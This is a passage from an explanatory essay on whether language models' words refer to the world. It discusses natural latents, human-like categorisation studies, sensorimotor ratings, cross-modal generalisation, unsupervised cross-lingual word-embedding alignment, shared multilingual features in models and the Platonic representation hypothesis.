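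Natural latents provide some basis for preferring one candidate referent over another. The parts of a rabbit move together, so the position of its head is a good guide to where its tail is, but a much poorer guide to the grass around it. A rabbit also keeps roughly the same shape from one moment to the next. These regularities make a whole rabbit a better candidate for what "rabbit" refers to than half a rabbit and a patch of grass.

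But Quine's own alternative interpretations remain possible. "A rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" are true in exactly the same situations, so the two variables carry the same information, and the mathematics of natural latents treats them as the same variable. Matching by similarity doesn't rule out these alternatives either, because if rabbits are 0.9 similar to hares, we could give undetached rabbit parts and undetached hare parts the same score. Even Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He accepts a little indeterminacy as long as the wild interpretations are ruled out.

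The same attitude seems right for language models. Quine's argument applies even to people who have spent their lives among rabbits, so if it shows that their word "rabbit" has no single definite referent, we can't demand one from a machine. A theory of grounding still has to explain why "rabbit" is about rabbits and not trucks.

### Fictional, social and interest-relative categories

Not every word names a natural kind. "Unicorn" doesn't refer to any real animal, but a procedure that had to match every word to an animal would still assign it one, perhaps a horse or a rhinoceros. "Unicorn" also comes close to meeting the conditions for a natural latent if the parts are stories and pictures, because we can learn from any of several stories that a unicorn looks like a horse with a horn. So a theory based on natural latents needs to explain why "dog" refers to animals and not to what stories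 about dogs have in common. The sentence "unicorns don't exist", which also appears in the text, is more theory in Putnam's sense, because it can't rule anything out until it is interpreted too.

Social categories can come close to being natural latents even though people create them. People decide what the speed limit is, but a visitor can still discover it from road signs, from how people drive or by asking a police officer. These sources mostly agree, so the limit comes close to being a natural latent for them. People can change the limit by changing what they do, but the visitor can't change it just by thinking about the road differently. Similarly, car makers could fill the gap between minivans and pickup trucks with new models, but until they do, anyone can find the gap. Text may even be a better source of information about social categories than about animals, because people make laws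 and contracts partly by writing them down.

Other categories depend on what someone wants. Dandelions are weeds on a lawn but not in the garden of someone who grows them for salad. Weeds share some properties, such as growing quickly and spreading easily, but a plant is a weed because somebody doesn't want it there. Whether a mushroom is toxic depends on what eats it, since some slugs eat mushrooms that would kill Harnad's castaway.

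Slater allows for interests even in science, since a cluster has to be stable only under changes that are relevant to the science using it. Doctors may want to know whether a heart attack would have been milder if the patient had received epinephrine sooner, but not whether it would have been milder if humans had evolved differently. A category could therefore be a natural kind for one science and not for another. Botanists classify tomatoes as fruit and cooks classify them as vegetables, and both categories support predictions, the first about seeds and the second about salads. A language model can often tell from the surrounding words which category is in use, but the structure it relies on comes from human purposes as well as from the properties of tomatoes.

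### Does physics favour one set of abstractions?

Wentworth also defends a much broader claim, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that a wide variety of minds would arrive at roughly the same abstractions because of how the world itself is structured. His standard example is a gas in a sealed container. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their collisions quickly wipe out almost all usable information about the gas's earlier state, except for a few quantities such as the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules. Anyone, human or alien, who wants to predict what the gas will do later does best to keep track of those quantities.

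But even physics may not single out one set of abstractions. To calculate the entropy of a gas, roughly a measure of its disorder, physicists usually divide its possible states into groups and count how many belong to each. The laws governing the molecules don't determine how to group the states. Temperature has no single microscopic basis either. In a simple gas, it depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion, but radiation, which contains no molecules, can also have a temperature.

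Theories at different scales don't always fit together neatly either. Physicists can often treat light as rays. Where the rays bunch together, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a sunlit cup, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory gives the correct brightness, but physicists still use rays to explain where the curves appear. If physics is a patchwork of theories like these, there may be no single best set of categories for every mind to discover. Different AI systems could then have similar categories simply because they all learn from text people wrote and photographs people took.

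Some of these points are weaker than others. Physicists have some freedom in how they group the states of a gas, but not all groupings are equally useful. Pressure and temperature predict whether a container will burst, while the position of one molecule predicts almost nothing. The word "temperature" also doesn't fail to refer just because temperature has several microscopic forms. The point about scale is harder to answer, because the definition of a natural latent assumes a division into parts, and creatures the size of a galaxy might divide the world so differently that they would have no concept of a dog.

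Words like "dog" and "truck" name things on a human scale, and a language model's training text comes from people who divide the world in much the same way as its readers. These shared categories are enough to make most rival interpretations of the text absurd, so the model doesn't need categories that every possible mind would share. But this also means that the categories reach the model through human senses and purposes, and the pattern of words narrows down what the words refer to only if something else connects the pattern to the world those people were writing about.

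## Do language models sort things into categories as people do?

If ordinary text reflects people's categories, a model trained on it should treat a robin as more similar to a sparrow than to a chair. Psychologists have measured how people categorise things since the 1970s, so researchers have plenty of human data to compare models with.

### Category boundaries and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) takes its human data from three classic studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. People in these studies had rated each item's *typicality*, meaning how good an example of its category it was. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

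The researchers collected the items' embeddings from more than 40 language models and used a program to cluster them by distance. They gave the program the number of clusters but not the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with people, the embeddings at the models' input averaged about 0.45, and those from the best later layers about 0.55. Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and even word2vec scored about as well as many recent models. Rough category boundaries therefore seem to require little more than the co-occurrence patterns that word2vec compresses.

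The models did much worse on typicality. If embeddings reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. But for most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also measured how well each way of sorting balances compression against detail. A category saves effort by treating different things alike, but it loses what distinguishes them. Their measure adds these two costs, and lower is better:

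L = complexity + β × distortion

*Complexity* is how many bits an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For N items in clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. They set the weight β to 1 in their comparison. Suppose each embedding were a single number: 0 for "robin", 1 for "sparrow", 10 for "chair" and 11 for "table".

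| Clusters | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| robin with chair, sparrow with table | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| robin with sparrow, chair with table | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| each on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Separating the birds from the furniture gives the lowest total. Shani and colleagues applied the measure to the real data and found that clusters from the models' embeddings always scored better than people's categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

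That conclusion seems too strong. Distortion depends on distances between embeddings, and the clustering program is designed to keep those distances small. People form categories on other grounds, such as what furniture is used for, so their categories would probably score worse on this measure however much or little people compress. The measure also did not correlate with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

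The weak result for typicality may also partly reflect the method, since a model can treat robins as typical birds without placing the words "robin" and "bird" close together. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked a model for typicality ratings directly. Their human data came from people in five countries who had listed members of eight categories, such as fruits and sports. The items listed most often counted as the most typical. They then told GPT-4o-mini, in each country's language, to answer as a 35-year-old living there and to rate each item from 1 to 10.

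The average correlation with people's rankings was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order, because French makes up an estimated 2.9% of the training data and English 28%. The Portuguese result is hard to interpret, since the Portuguese lists came from children aged 3 to 12. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the model may have seen the published lists during training.

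### The odd one out

Another way to study categories is to show people three things and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the chair from a robin, a sparrow and a chair has judged the two birds to be the most alike. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. A program can turn these choices into a list of numbers for each object, each measuring a property that seems to influence people's choices.

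Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, make the same kind of choice. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they described each system's choices with 66 numbers, or dimensions, per object, and the models' numbers closely matched people's. Most of these dimensions are easy to name. The human ones listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "animal-related", "food-related", "metallic or artificial" and "red".

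It isn't clear how much images help. The news agency Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models matched people's choices better in Du's study. But when Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models on 128 of the objects, training on images and the number of parameters made little difference. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was one of the strongest predictors of a human-like result. This fine-tuning may help a model understand the question without changing its categories. The researchers inferred the categories from the model's answers, so a model that often misunderstood the question would appear to have strange ones.

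Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked instead at the internal states of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had only learned to predict text. They gave the model descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a new description to complete. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". The model got 80% right with one example pair and 89% with 24.

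They also added a misleading example that paired the test description with a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the string. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, the model gave the right word more often, so it wasn't just copying what had followed that description earlier.

The researchers treated the internal state from which the model produces its answer as its representation of the object described. When they assigned each object to the category whose average member was closest, they got the same category as people 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for an older kind of word embedding. But the internal states predicted only 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. Guessing would get a third right, and the best possible score was about 67.7% because people disagree with each other. People made these choices while looking at pictures,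 and the model did worst when the choice depended on colour or texture.

### Colours, smells and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined this gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 English words that people had rated on 18 scales. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, rated the same words, as did GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. At first, the ChatGPT models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

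Two people's ratings never match perfectly. The researchers therefore checked whether each model agreed with individual people any less than those people agreed with each other:

| Kind of scale | Example | Comparisons | No evidence of lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | how good or bad a thing is | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | how much people experience it by smell | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | how much people experience it by using their hands | 20 | 2 |

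GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Its ratings still correlated with people's average ratings on two scales where it failed, touch (0.76) and hands and arms (0.66). The researchers suggest that movement is hardest because people don't describe it much. For example, few writers explain how they hold their fingers when they open a jar.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on scales closely related to vision, including touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to separate the causes. All four models are also old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

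*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses simple word embeddings to predict people's sensorimotor ratings, because large models may have been trained on images or on the test data. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) deliberately trains language models on such ratings. This can give a model better information about what people sense, but even a model that matched the ratings perfectly would not have sensorimotor grounding, because it would still have no senses.

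### From "crow" to "bird" in pictures

A harder test is whether a model can apply category relations it learned from text to pictures. Someone who has read that crows are birds, and then learns to recognise crows, can say that a photograph of a crow shows a bird. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can do the same.

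Their system has three parts. An *image encoder* turns a photograph into lists of numbers. A *projector*, a small network with two layers, converts these into the kind of lists that the language model uses for words. The *language model* receives the converted picture and a question, such as "Is there a koala in this image?", and answers yes or no. The researchers trained only the projector and left the other two parts unchanged. They mainly used an encoder called DINOv2, which had learned from images without text or labels, so it couldn't have learned the word "bird".

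The photographs show 1,216 kinds of things from 53 broader categories, such as birds, vehicles and vegetables. In the strictest version of the experiment, the projector's training included questions about crows, parrots and koalas, but none about birds or animals. The researchers then asked about the broader categories, using new photographs. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the system scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 39.2.

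Several controls suggest that this ability comes from the language model. When the researchers asked smaller models in words whether one thing was a type of another, the models usually answered correctly. When they replaced the language model with one whose parameters were random, the system still learned to recognise crows and koalas but performed close to chance on the broader categories. Using an image encoder that had learned from captions made no significant difference.

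The language model might simply be applying a rule: the projector signals "crow", and crows are birds. To test this, the researchers trained new projectors on wrong labels. In one version, they shuffled the labels within each category, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with pictures of eagles. In another, they shuffled labels across categories, so that "crow" might go with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The rule should work equally well in both versions, because "crow" is still the name of a bird. These are the scores with the largest model:

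| Labels in training | Score on the broader categories |
|---|---|
| correct | 78.4 |
| shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| shuffled across categories | 50.0 |

A system trained to call penguins crows could still classify them as birds, but one trained to call kayaks crows and hummus cardinals did no better than chance at classifying both as birds. This seems to be because pictures of birds look alike, while pictures of kayaks and hummus don't. In the original experiment, categories with more similar pictures also had higher scores, but how well the language model handled a category in words had no detectable effect.

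A plausible explanation is that the projector converts similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. If pictures of crows, parrots and cardinals all end up in one region of the language model's space, a new picture of a bird will land there too, and the model can treat the whole region as birds. On this view, what the model learned from text is more like a map that places members of a category close together than a list of rules. The model can use this map for pictures when similar pictures are also placed close together.

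This resembles Harnad's story about the zebra. Training connects "crow" and "parrot" with pictures, and "bird" is connected through its relations to those words. Harnad thinks that descriptions can't ground anything for a system that starts without grounded words. But here the language model learned the relations before any of its words were connected to pictures, and the relations became useful once some words were. Harnad could reply that the words were ungrounded until then, and that pictures aren't enough without action. Even so, once another source supplies the first connections, a model can use what it learned from ungrounded text to make many of the others.

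The experiment covers only one kind of relation, in English, and the models were small by current standards. The researchers also wanted to test whether a system could work out "above" from examples of "below", but the system never learned to answer the questions it was trained on.

### Similar categories and reference

In a smaller experiment, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues swapped the labels of whole categories, so that pictures of school supplies, for example, got the names of birds and vice versa. The pictures within each category still resembled one another. The system learned, to some extent, to treat pictures of school supplies as pictures of birds. On broader categories absent from training, it scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the same data with correct labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 34.7.

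This is very close to Putnam's scrambled interpretations. The language model's relations between "crow", "parrot" and "bird" were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the words went with birds in one case and with school supplies in the other. That difference came from the labels the researchers gave the photographs.

A close match with human judgements does not settle whether a language model's concepts refer to things in the world. A spreadsheet of people's odd-one-out choices would match their judgements perfectly, but its numbers are about robins and chairs only because of how people collected and use them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accordingly present their results as support for the conceptual role theory that Piantadosi and Hill defend, not as evidence that the model's concepts refer.

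A poor match doesn't show that reference is missing either. In Gupta's data, the average correlation between rankings by people in two countries was as low as 0.25, though speakers of both languages were naming real animals and vegetables. People born blind also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colours, but when they say that blood is red, they are talking about the same colour as everyone else.

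## Do language models represent different languages in one structure?

Most research on models' categories uses English. If the relations a model learns reflect the world people write about, and not just the habits of English writers, a model trained only on Italian should learn roughly the same relations. Years before ChatGPT, researchers found a way to test this with simple word embeddings.

### Rotating one language onto another

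Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, trace the idea to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that embeddings trained separately on different languages have similar shapes, even for languages as far apart as English and Vietnamese. The coordinates don't match, because each training run starts from random numbers. But if the distances between words are about the same in both languages, we should be able to turn one space until its words land on their translations. Here is an invented example with only two coordinates:

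| English word | Position | Italian word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | cane | (0, 1) |
| wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | lupo | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| truck | (0, 1) | camion | (−1, 0) |

A quarter turn anticlockwise takes each English word to its translation. The same turn moves "car", which we can't translate yet, from (0.28, 0.96) to (−0.96, 0.28). If the closest Italian word is "macchina" at (−0.94, 0.34), we guess that it means "car".

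Real embeddings often have 300 coordinates and never match exactly, so a program has to find the best compromise. It puts the English embeddings of some known pairs in the rows of a table X, and the embeddings of their Italian translations in the same rows of a table Y. It then solves the *Procrustes problem*:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖ over all orthogonal W

W is a square table of numbers that moves every English embedding, and ‖XW − Y‖ measures how far the moved words are from their translations overall. "Orthogonal" means W can only rotate or mirror the space, not stretch it, so the cosine similarities between English words stay the same. This restriction matters because a program that could move each word separately could match English with any list of points.

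The problem has an exact solution. The program calculates XᵀY, which records how the English coordinates vary with the Italian ones. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ only stretches. Removing Σ gives the best W, UVᵀ.

### A dictionary without translations

Mikolov and colleagues started with 5,000 known pairs, but Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) start with none in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. They use uneven similarities between words, like those that made it possible to match three unknown words to dogs, wolves and trucks. For each of the 4,000 most common words in each language, they list its similarities to the others in that language and sort the numbers by size. They then pair the words whose lists look most alike. This can work because a word's list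 can identify it even if nobody knows which number belongs to which neighbour. The list for "two", for example, resembles the one for Italian "due" much more than the one for "cane".

Only 0.52% of the first English-Italian dictionary is correct, but that is better than chance, and the program improves it by repeating two steps. It solves the Procrustes problem for the current dictionary, then makes a new dictionary by pairing each word with a close neighbour in the other language. Because correct pairs all fit the same rotation while wrong pairs fit different ones, even a few correct pairs can bring the rotation closer to the right one. The final dictionaries were 48% correct for Italian and German, 37% for Spanish and 33% for Finnish. With a random first dictionary, accuracy stayed close to zero.

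Conneau and colleagues find the first rotation by training a network to distinguish rotated English embeddings from real Italian ones, while their program adjusts the rotation to make this as hard as possible. Once the two sets of embeddings roughly overlap, the program takes common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as translations, and solves the Procrustes problem for these pairs to refine the rotation.

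Both methods have to deal with *hubs*, words that are close to so many others that they keep turning up as translations. The programs correct for this by scoring a possible pair as

2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a word's average similarity to its ten closest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so it needs an especially high cosine to win. Without this correction, Artetxe's program got no English-Italian translations right.

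Conneau and colleagues tested their program on 1,500 English words, with 200,000 candidate translations for each. They compared it with a program that had a dictionary of 5,000 words to start from:

| Translating into | No known pairs | 5,000 words with known translations |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
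| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For the three closest languages, the known pairs made no real difference. The Chinese score is much lower but perhaps more striking, since the program found correct translations for a third of the words even though Chinese has a different script and almost no common ancestry with English. Esperanto scored low partly because the test accepted too few of the possible translations.

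### Where the match fails

These methods assume that the two spaces have almost the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested this in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) by linking each word in a small group to its nearest neighbours. The links between the ten most common English nouns formed a different pattern from the links between their German translations. In a second test of ten random groups of English nouns and their Spanish translations, the patterns matched for only one group.

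They also ran Conneau's program on languages it hadn't been used on before. For comparison, they solved the Procrustes problem, taking words spelled the same in both languages, such as names, as the known pairs.

| Translating into | No known pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
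| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

Using more text, even 1.7 billion words, didn't help with Finnish. The researchers suspect that grammar is part of the problem, because Finnish nouns have more than ten cases, so a single English word corresponds to many Finnish forms, each with its own embedding. But the structure wasn't entirely missing, since in about one run in ten the same program did as well on Finnish, Greek and Estonian as on Turkish. Artetxe's program also reached 33% for Finnish with other training text. The near-zero scores therefore seem to be partly due to the search getting stuck.

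Similarity between the texts mattered at least as much as similarity between the languages. Søgaard and colleagues took English and Spanish text from Wikipedia, the European Parliament and medical documents. The program did well when both languages came from the same source, but its accuracy was close to zero when they came from different ones. It also failed when the researchers made the two sets of embeddings with different algorithms. Conneau and colleagues had already found a smaller effect of source text with Italian, where accuracy was 66% for embeddings from Wikipedia but 45% for embeddings from general web text.

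### One model, many languages

A modern language model learns dozens of languages at once, without anyone rotating one language's word vectors to match another's. It could use one representation of a lemon in every language, or a separate one for each. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with *activation patching*, which means copying a model's internal state as it processes one text and inserting it while the model processes another. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and learned mostly from English.

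In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. In another, it had to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the state at the very end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the copied state | The model's usual answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
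| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying an early state did not change the model's answer. Copying one from the middle changed the language of the answer but not the fruit it named, and copying a late one changed both. In this task, then, the model determines the language of its answer before the content.

The researchers next tried to change the concept without changing the language. They copied the states at the German word for "book" over the states at the French word for "lemon". When the copying started at any layer up to the fifteenth, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

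That could still happen if the model had a German "book" and a French "book" and a separate way of translating each into Chinese. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, and replaced the state for the French "lemon" with that average. Averaging five separate concepts should have made the translation less reliable, but the model produced the Chinese for "book" more reliably than before. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages didn't improve the results, so the gain came from mixing languages.

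One of the five input languages was Chinese, which may have made a Chinese answer easier. But the model could also write English definitions from averages that contained no English, and these were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote from the English word. Dumas and colleagues found the same benefit from averaging in several other models. They tested only simple concepts, mostly things one could draw, not words like "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

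In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They had it complete "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each become active for a recognisable topic, and found that the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated features for largeness, which language-specific features turned into "large" or its translation.

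The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| What they replaced | What they put in | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| the features for opposites | features for synonyms, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| the features for smallness | features for heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| the features for the prompt's language | features for another language | the same answer in the other language |

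The first replacement worked in French and Chinese even though the features came from English, which is good evidence that the languages share them. But it needed activity about six times the normal level, so these features are probably not the whole mechanism. The researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations. These shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were largely specific to one language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

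### Is the shared structure English?

If a model has one structure for all its languages, that structure might be English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) is named after a neuroscience theory that a "hub" in the brain combines information from the separate senses. It reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar states in a model's middle layers. To see what such a state contains, researchers can apply the model's final step directly to it, skipping the remaining layers. For models that learned mostly from English, this often yields English words, even when the input and output are both in another language. Interventions that use English can also steer what the model writes in other languages.

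Anthropic's researchers found a milder bias toward English. The features for largeness were shared across languages, but they were connected more directly to the English word "large" than to its translations, as if English were the default output.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a more direct test with models trained on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations appeared even when the training text had no English or no dominant language. A model therefore doesn't need English to link its other languages, although a model trained mostly on English may well rely on it. As in the other experiments, the researchers could switch the output language by changing a small set of features, here in the last layers.

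A shared structure doesn't make a model equally good in every language. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of sentences in 17 languages. One sentence in each pair is true, such as "A toaster is used for heating food". The other has a different subject, such as a refrigerator, a coffee maker or a wren. The researchers asked the model which sentence was right, compared the probabilities it gave the two, and trained a simple program to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's internal states.

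The model did well in English but much worse in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan. Scores also tended to be lower for languages that pack more grammar into each word. In most languages, the model easily rejected wrens but had more trouble rejecting coffee makers. He et al. conclude that models lack a universal mechanism for reasoning about meaning.

One fairly small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. The sentences may also partly explain the poor scores, since GPT-4o assembled them after people had checked the translated concepts and properties. The paper's Hungarian example leaves out the ending that marks the toaster as the object of the verb, and mistakes like this are most likely in languages with many endings. The model could also have a shared structure and still score poorly if it often fails to connect a Hungarian word to the right place in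 that structure.

### How alike are the languages themselves?

Even a perfect model shouldn't represent all languages identically if their speakers connect ideas differently. Molly Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 35 languages from 11 families in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They made separate embeddings from each language's Wikipedia and measured the distance between every two words in a large sample. For each pair of languages, they then checked whether words far apart in one were also far apart in the other.

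Distances within a group of related words were more similar across languages than distances between groups. For example, "earth" may be near "sun" and "sacred" near "deity" in two languages that differ in how close astronomy is to religion. With ten broad groups, the correlation between languages was only about 0.04 higher within groups than between them, but the gap widened with narrower groups. Concrete words, like those for food and parts of the body, were also more similar across languages than abstract ones like "injustice". For 20 of 22 basic words, including "water", the embeddings were more alike in languages whose speakers live closer together.

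Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different topics, and automatic translation introduces errors. Molly Lewis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 38,500 English essays that speakers of the same 35 languages had written for a language test. These essays answered the same set of questions and needed no translation, yet they showed the same pattern, with a gap of about 0.06. The writers seem to carry associations from their first language into English, a kind of "semantic accent". However, each language had only about 1,100 short essays, which is very little text for making embeddings.

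These differences help explain why a single rotation never matches two languages exactly. If astronomy is closer to religion in one language than in another, no rotation can match both words exactly. But such differences needn't affect what the words refer to, just as blind and sighted people can mean the same colours by their words despite knowing different things about them.

### Does a dictionary prove reference?

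Søgaard, who helped to find the limits of these methods in 2018, later used their success in an argument about meaning:

1. If language models learned only syntax or inferential role, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without translations.
2. People can extract such dictionaries.
3. So language models have learned more than syntax and inferential role.

Søgaard says the extra ingredient is at least the weak kind of reference, which links words to some representation of the world. The second premise is true for many pairs of languages, but it supports the conclusion only if the match has no more ordinary cause.

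Shared vocabulary is one possible cause. It doesn't explain the early results, because the programs that worked without known pairs never compared spellings, and Conneau's worked for Russian and Chinese. In the 2018 tests on Spanish, the program was less accurate at translating words with the same spelling and meaning in both languages (46%) than words with different spellings (62%). In a multilingual model, though, names, numbers and borrowed words can be the same tokens in several languages, and the rest of the vocabulary could line up around them. Dumas and colleagues compared only answers with no tokens in common, but this doesn't remove shared tokens from the training text.

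Translated text raises a similar problem. A multilingual model has almost certainly read phrasebooks, bilingual websites and translated novels, and could have learned from them that "dog" and the Italian "cane" correspond. The separate embeddings were trained without sentences paired with their translations. Søgaard and colleagues do describe Wikipedia as a "near-parallel corpus", because its versions cover so many of the same subjects, but Artetxe's program worked without Wikipedia, on text from the web and the news. The older, cruder embeddings are therefore better evidence for this argument, although the recent experiments reveal much more about how a model works.

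The match could also come from the way people describe things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* raises the possibility that shared structure reflects the biology, environment and culture that all human writers have in common, rather than meaning itself. The experiments with mismatched texts fit this suggestion. Members of the European Parliament and the editors of Wikipedia live in the same world, but the program couldn't match English text from one group with Spanish text from the other. It seems to have depended on people writing about similar things in similar ways. Still, when the program was given identically spelled words as known pairs, its accuracy was decent in many of the mismatched cases, so some of the structure remains when the subject changes.

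None of these causes would make the match trivial, since human habits of description partly reflect what the world is like. The first premise is the bigger problem. Words in two languages can have matching inferential roles, and a program can pair them by those roles without using reference. "Unicorn" should pair with Italian "unicorno" as readily as "horse" with "cavallo", as long as English and Italian speakers tell similar stories about unicorns.

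The 2018 results by word class support the same conclusion. If the program relied on words referring to objects, it should do best on nouns. For Spanish it got 81% of nouns right, but also 80% of adverbs and 86% of adjectives. For Hungarian it got only 27% of nouns right, compared with 52% of adverbs and 53% of adjectives. Hungarian nouns have many different endings, which may explain their low score, but the adverb and adjective scores show that the program can match words like "quickly" that don't refer to objects.

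The argument would also apply too broadly. The embeddings in these experiments came from word2vec and its close relatives, so if extracting a dictionary requires reference, then a compressed table of how often Italian words occur together already refers to dogs. Søgaard might accept this for weak reference, but most people who ask whether a model's words refer mean something stronger.

Søgaard has a good answer to Newman's objection. These programs have to use the existing cosine similarities and can't invent whatever relation they need. Søgaard argues that language models themselves rely on these similarities to draw inferences. Matching thousands of words under that restriction is a real discovery about the two languages, but it only matches one body of text to another. Someone who knew neither Italian nor Finnish could run Artetxe's program on a library in each language and learn that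 "cane" goes with "koira" without finding out that either word refers to dogs. A reader who already knew Finnish could learn from that pairing what "cane" refers to, like Harnad's learner who already has a first language.

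## Do models of text and models of images arrive at the same structure?

Photographs are a different kind of evidence from text, because a camera records a dog without using any word for it. If a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text both place dogs close to wolves and far from trucks, habits of writing can't fully explain the shared arrangement.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

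*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and better models recover more of the events themselves.

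They expect this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that have to do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks should also be more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and networks in general tend towards simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which consists of a series of separate events. Each kind of record, such as photographs or words, has exactly one item for each event, and no two events share an item. A network learns to distinguish items that occur close together in time from items picked at random, much as word2vec does with words. In the best embedding for this task, the dot product of two items equals their PMI, which compares how often they occur together with chance, plus a constant. Replacing every event with its own photograph or its own word doesn't change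 how often things occur together, so

PMI(photo a, photo b) = PMI(event a, event b) = PMI(word a, word b)

Both networks therefore learn the same table, and apart from the constant, their embeddings can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption. Suppose barking dogs and sleeping dogs are equally common, but barking dogs occur near postmen 7.5 times as often as chance predicts, and sleeping dogs only half as often. Photographs that distinguish the two give PMIs with postmen of 2.9 and −1 bits, but a text that calls both "dog" gives a single PMI of 2 bits, so the tables no longer match. Huh and colleagues accept that real records lose information, noting that no picture can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. They also found that more detailed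 captions match pictures better, as the argument predicts.

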